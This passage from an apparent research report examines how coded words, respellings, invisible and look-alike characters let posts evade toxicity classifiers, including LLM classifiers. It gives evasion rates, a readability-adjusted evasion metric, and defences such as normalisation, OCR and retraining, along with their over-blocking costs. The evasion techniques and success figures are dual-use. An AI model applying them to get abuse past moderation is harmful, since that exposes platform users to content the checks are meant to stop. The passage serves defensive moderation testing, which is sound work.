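where U is the share of readers who understand the post and D is the chance that the classifier flags it. Putting the study's fitted curves for GPT-4o-mini into this formula gives at most about 3% for code words, and about 35% for respellings that turn a word into a different real word. The second curve fits the data only loosely, so the 35% is approximate.

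A post written in code can be very effective inside a group that knows the code but nearly worthless for reaching strangers. Four code words got 80% of the sentences past the classifier, and an audience that already knew the code would understand them all.

### Coded vocabulary on real platforms

Invented disguises may not resemble what people post. Firoozfar and colleagues collected 1,400 TikTok captions and 600 Bluesky posts between October 2025 and May 2026, and two trained annotators marked every coded expression. They found at least one in 44.8% of the posts. The researchers deliberately included many posts with words that earlier studies had linked to coded language, so this figure doesn't estimate how common codes are.

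Three models then classified posts by whether they contained a code. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.4 was right 78.5% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 82.2% and DeepSeek V4 79.8%. Describing the 11 mechanisms in the prompt raised these figures to 84.3%, 83.2% and 82.8%. With the description, GPT-5.4 found 62% of the coded expressions instead of 48%, but a larger share of what it marked was wrong. Some older, narrower lists of mechanisms made the models do worse than no list.

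Conventional classifiers were much less accurate on unfamiliar codes. Firoozfar and colleagues trained two of them and tested each only on posts whose source keywords hadn't appeared in training. Both were right about 68% of the time, compared with 55% for always answering "no code". A moderation system trained on last month's codes faces roughly the same problem when new ones appear.

Coded language does not always hide a violation. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) assembled 7,744 Chinese-language Google Maps reviews with coded expressions marked, and even strong models often missed these expressions. As the title suggests, a coded review may only be a complaint about the food, so a platform that treated every code as suspicious would remove a lot of restaurant criticism.

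Banning a term can also make the next one harder to find. The study of eating-disorder videos describes a cycle in which platforms ban specific words, users invent replacements, and the conversation moves to images and sounds that text filters can't read. An innocent reference can also take on a harmful meaning after a cultural event. A tester therefore needs to record the date of a list of codes, as with a list of card prices.

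### Counting only what readers understand

The readability-adjusted evasion rate at budget B is the share of initially detected items for which the attacker finds, within that budget, a single version that both evades the classifier and conveys its original meaning to readers.

Suppose that 80 of 100 disguised posts pass moderation and readers understand 50 of the 100. At most 20 of the understood posts can be ones that failed to pass, so at least 30 must both pass and be understood. The joint rate is therefore between 30% and 50%, and the two averages alone can't narrow that range.

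Multiplying them gives 40%, which is right only if passing and being understood are unrelated. They usually aren't. Suppose half the posts carry a light disguise and half a heavy one:

| Disguise | Pass | Understood | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| Heavy | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Average | 80% | 50% | 32% |

Within each row, whether a message passes the filter is unrelated to whether readers understand it. The true figure is 32%, near the bottom of the range. Fillies and colleagues' formula has the same weakness if a tester applies it to averages across different kinds of disguise. Invisible characters are the exception because they don't make a message harder to read, so the joint rate of evasion and understanding equals the ordinary evasion rate.

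A simulated attacker optimised only to evade moderation will tend to obfuscate posts so heavily that people struggle to read them, so its evasion rate will overstate the threat. Its search needs a readability check, perhaps by a language model, and people need to judge the finished posts.

The readers should come from the intended audience and write down what each post says before seeing the original. Some of the disguised posts should be harmless, so that a reader who always answers "it's an insult" doesn't score well. The readers should also see some undisguised posts, since people misunderstand those too. With 100 posts and a joint rate of 32%, the 95% confidence interval runs from 24% to 42%, so more posts would help.

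*Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) came close to this design. Three native speakers reconstructed 500 disguised Korean sentences. Their reconstructions averaged 82 out of 100 on a measure of character overlap with the originals, compared with 36 for a language model trained on the task. The speakers could clearly read the disguised text, but they were making an effort to, and someone scrolling past a post may not. The study also didn't compare each sentence's readability with whether it got past a classifier.

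### Normalising, reading images and retraining

Text normalisation converts a post to a standard form before the classifier sees it, by removing invisible characters, replacing look-alikes and correcting spelling. It works best against changes that carry no meaning, but even then it needs care because some scripts and emoji depend on invisible joining characters. In tests by Gröndahl and colleagues, a spell-checker raised one model's F1 score on misspelled hate speech from 0.27 to 0.68, but another's only from 0.23 to 0.43.

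A more general method is to turn the text into an image and read it back with character recognition, so that the classifier gets the text a person would see. Boucher and colleagues tested this on a translation system, with 500 disguised sentences for each kind of attack. It stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most of those that used look-alikes. It also lowered translation quality on ordinary text by 6.2%, because character recognition sometimes misread it. They didn't test it on a toxicity classifier. Character recognition also lets a platform check words inside pictures, although changing the font may then be enough to cause a misreading.

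Retraining on disguised examples can work very well when the next attack resembles the last. In the Korean study, Lee and colleagues trained a multilingual classifier on ordinary abuse, and it scored 95.1 out of 100 on undisguised sentences and 53.7 on disguised ones. Training on disguised sentences instead raised the disguised score to 89.6 and slightly improved the undisguised score. But the same rules produced both the training and the test sentences, so the result doesn't cover new kinds of disguise. When the researchers tried to reconstruct 144 disguised reviews from real websites, one retrained language model's overlap score was 22, compared with 36 on the study's own sentences.

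After Yang and colleagues retrained GPT-4o-mini on ten examples, it detected at least 95% of toxic posts for each of three kinds of disguise, up from 51–73%. But it also flagged 30.6% of harmless posts, up from 2.7%. Its explanations showed that it had misread 43–74% of the disguised posts, so it had apparently learned to flag odd-looking text. If 1% of a million posts were toxic, and all of those used the disguise that splits characters into parts, the retrained model would catch about 3,900 more toxic posts than before and wrongly flag about 276,000 more harmless ones, or 71 for each extra catch.

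The Korean training data probably avoided this because it included disguised versions of harmless sentences. A classifier that has seen both harmful and harmless sentences in disguise can't use the disguise itself as evidence of harm. Anyone retraining a moderation model should include disguised harmless sentences in both the training and test data.

Over-blocking harms some groups more than others. A normaliser may treat dialect spellings as evasion, and Firoozfar and colleagues point to research that treats non-standard spelling as a deliberate way of expressing style and identity. Reclaimed words are slurs that members of a group use for themselves, often with affection, and a filter that doesn't account for the speaker will remove them. Perspective has made a related error. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) explains that most training comments that mentioned a race, religion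 or gender were toxic, so the model learned to associate such mentions with toxicity.

Negation has been a problem for almost as long. In 2017, Hosseini and colleagues added "not" to the insults in their nine phrases, but the scores stayed between 65% and 84%. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) treats this as an open weakness and notes that the developers advise against using Perspective for fully automated moderation because of its errors.

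The overall rate of wrongful flags can hide these harms. Suppose a defence wrongly flags 8% of harmless posts by speakers of a dialect and 0.6% of everyone else's. If the dialect speakers write one post in 20, the overall rate is about 1%, which may look acceptable. A tester should therefore run the defence separately on each group's harmless posts, as labelled by members of that group, and report those rates beside the drop in readable evasions.
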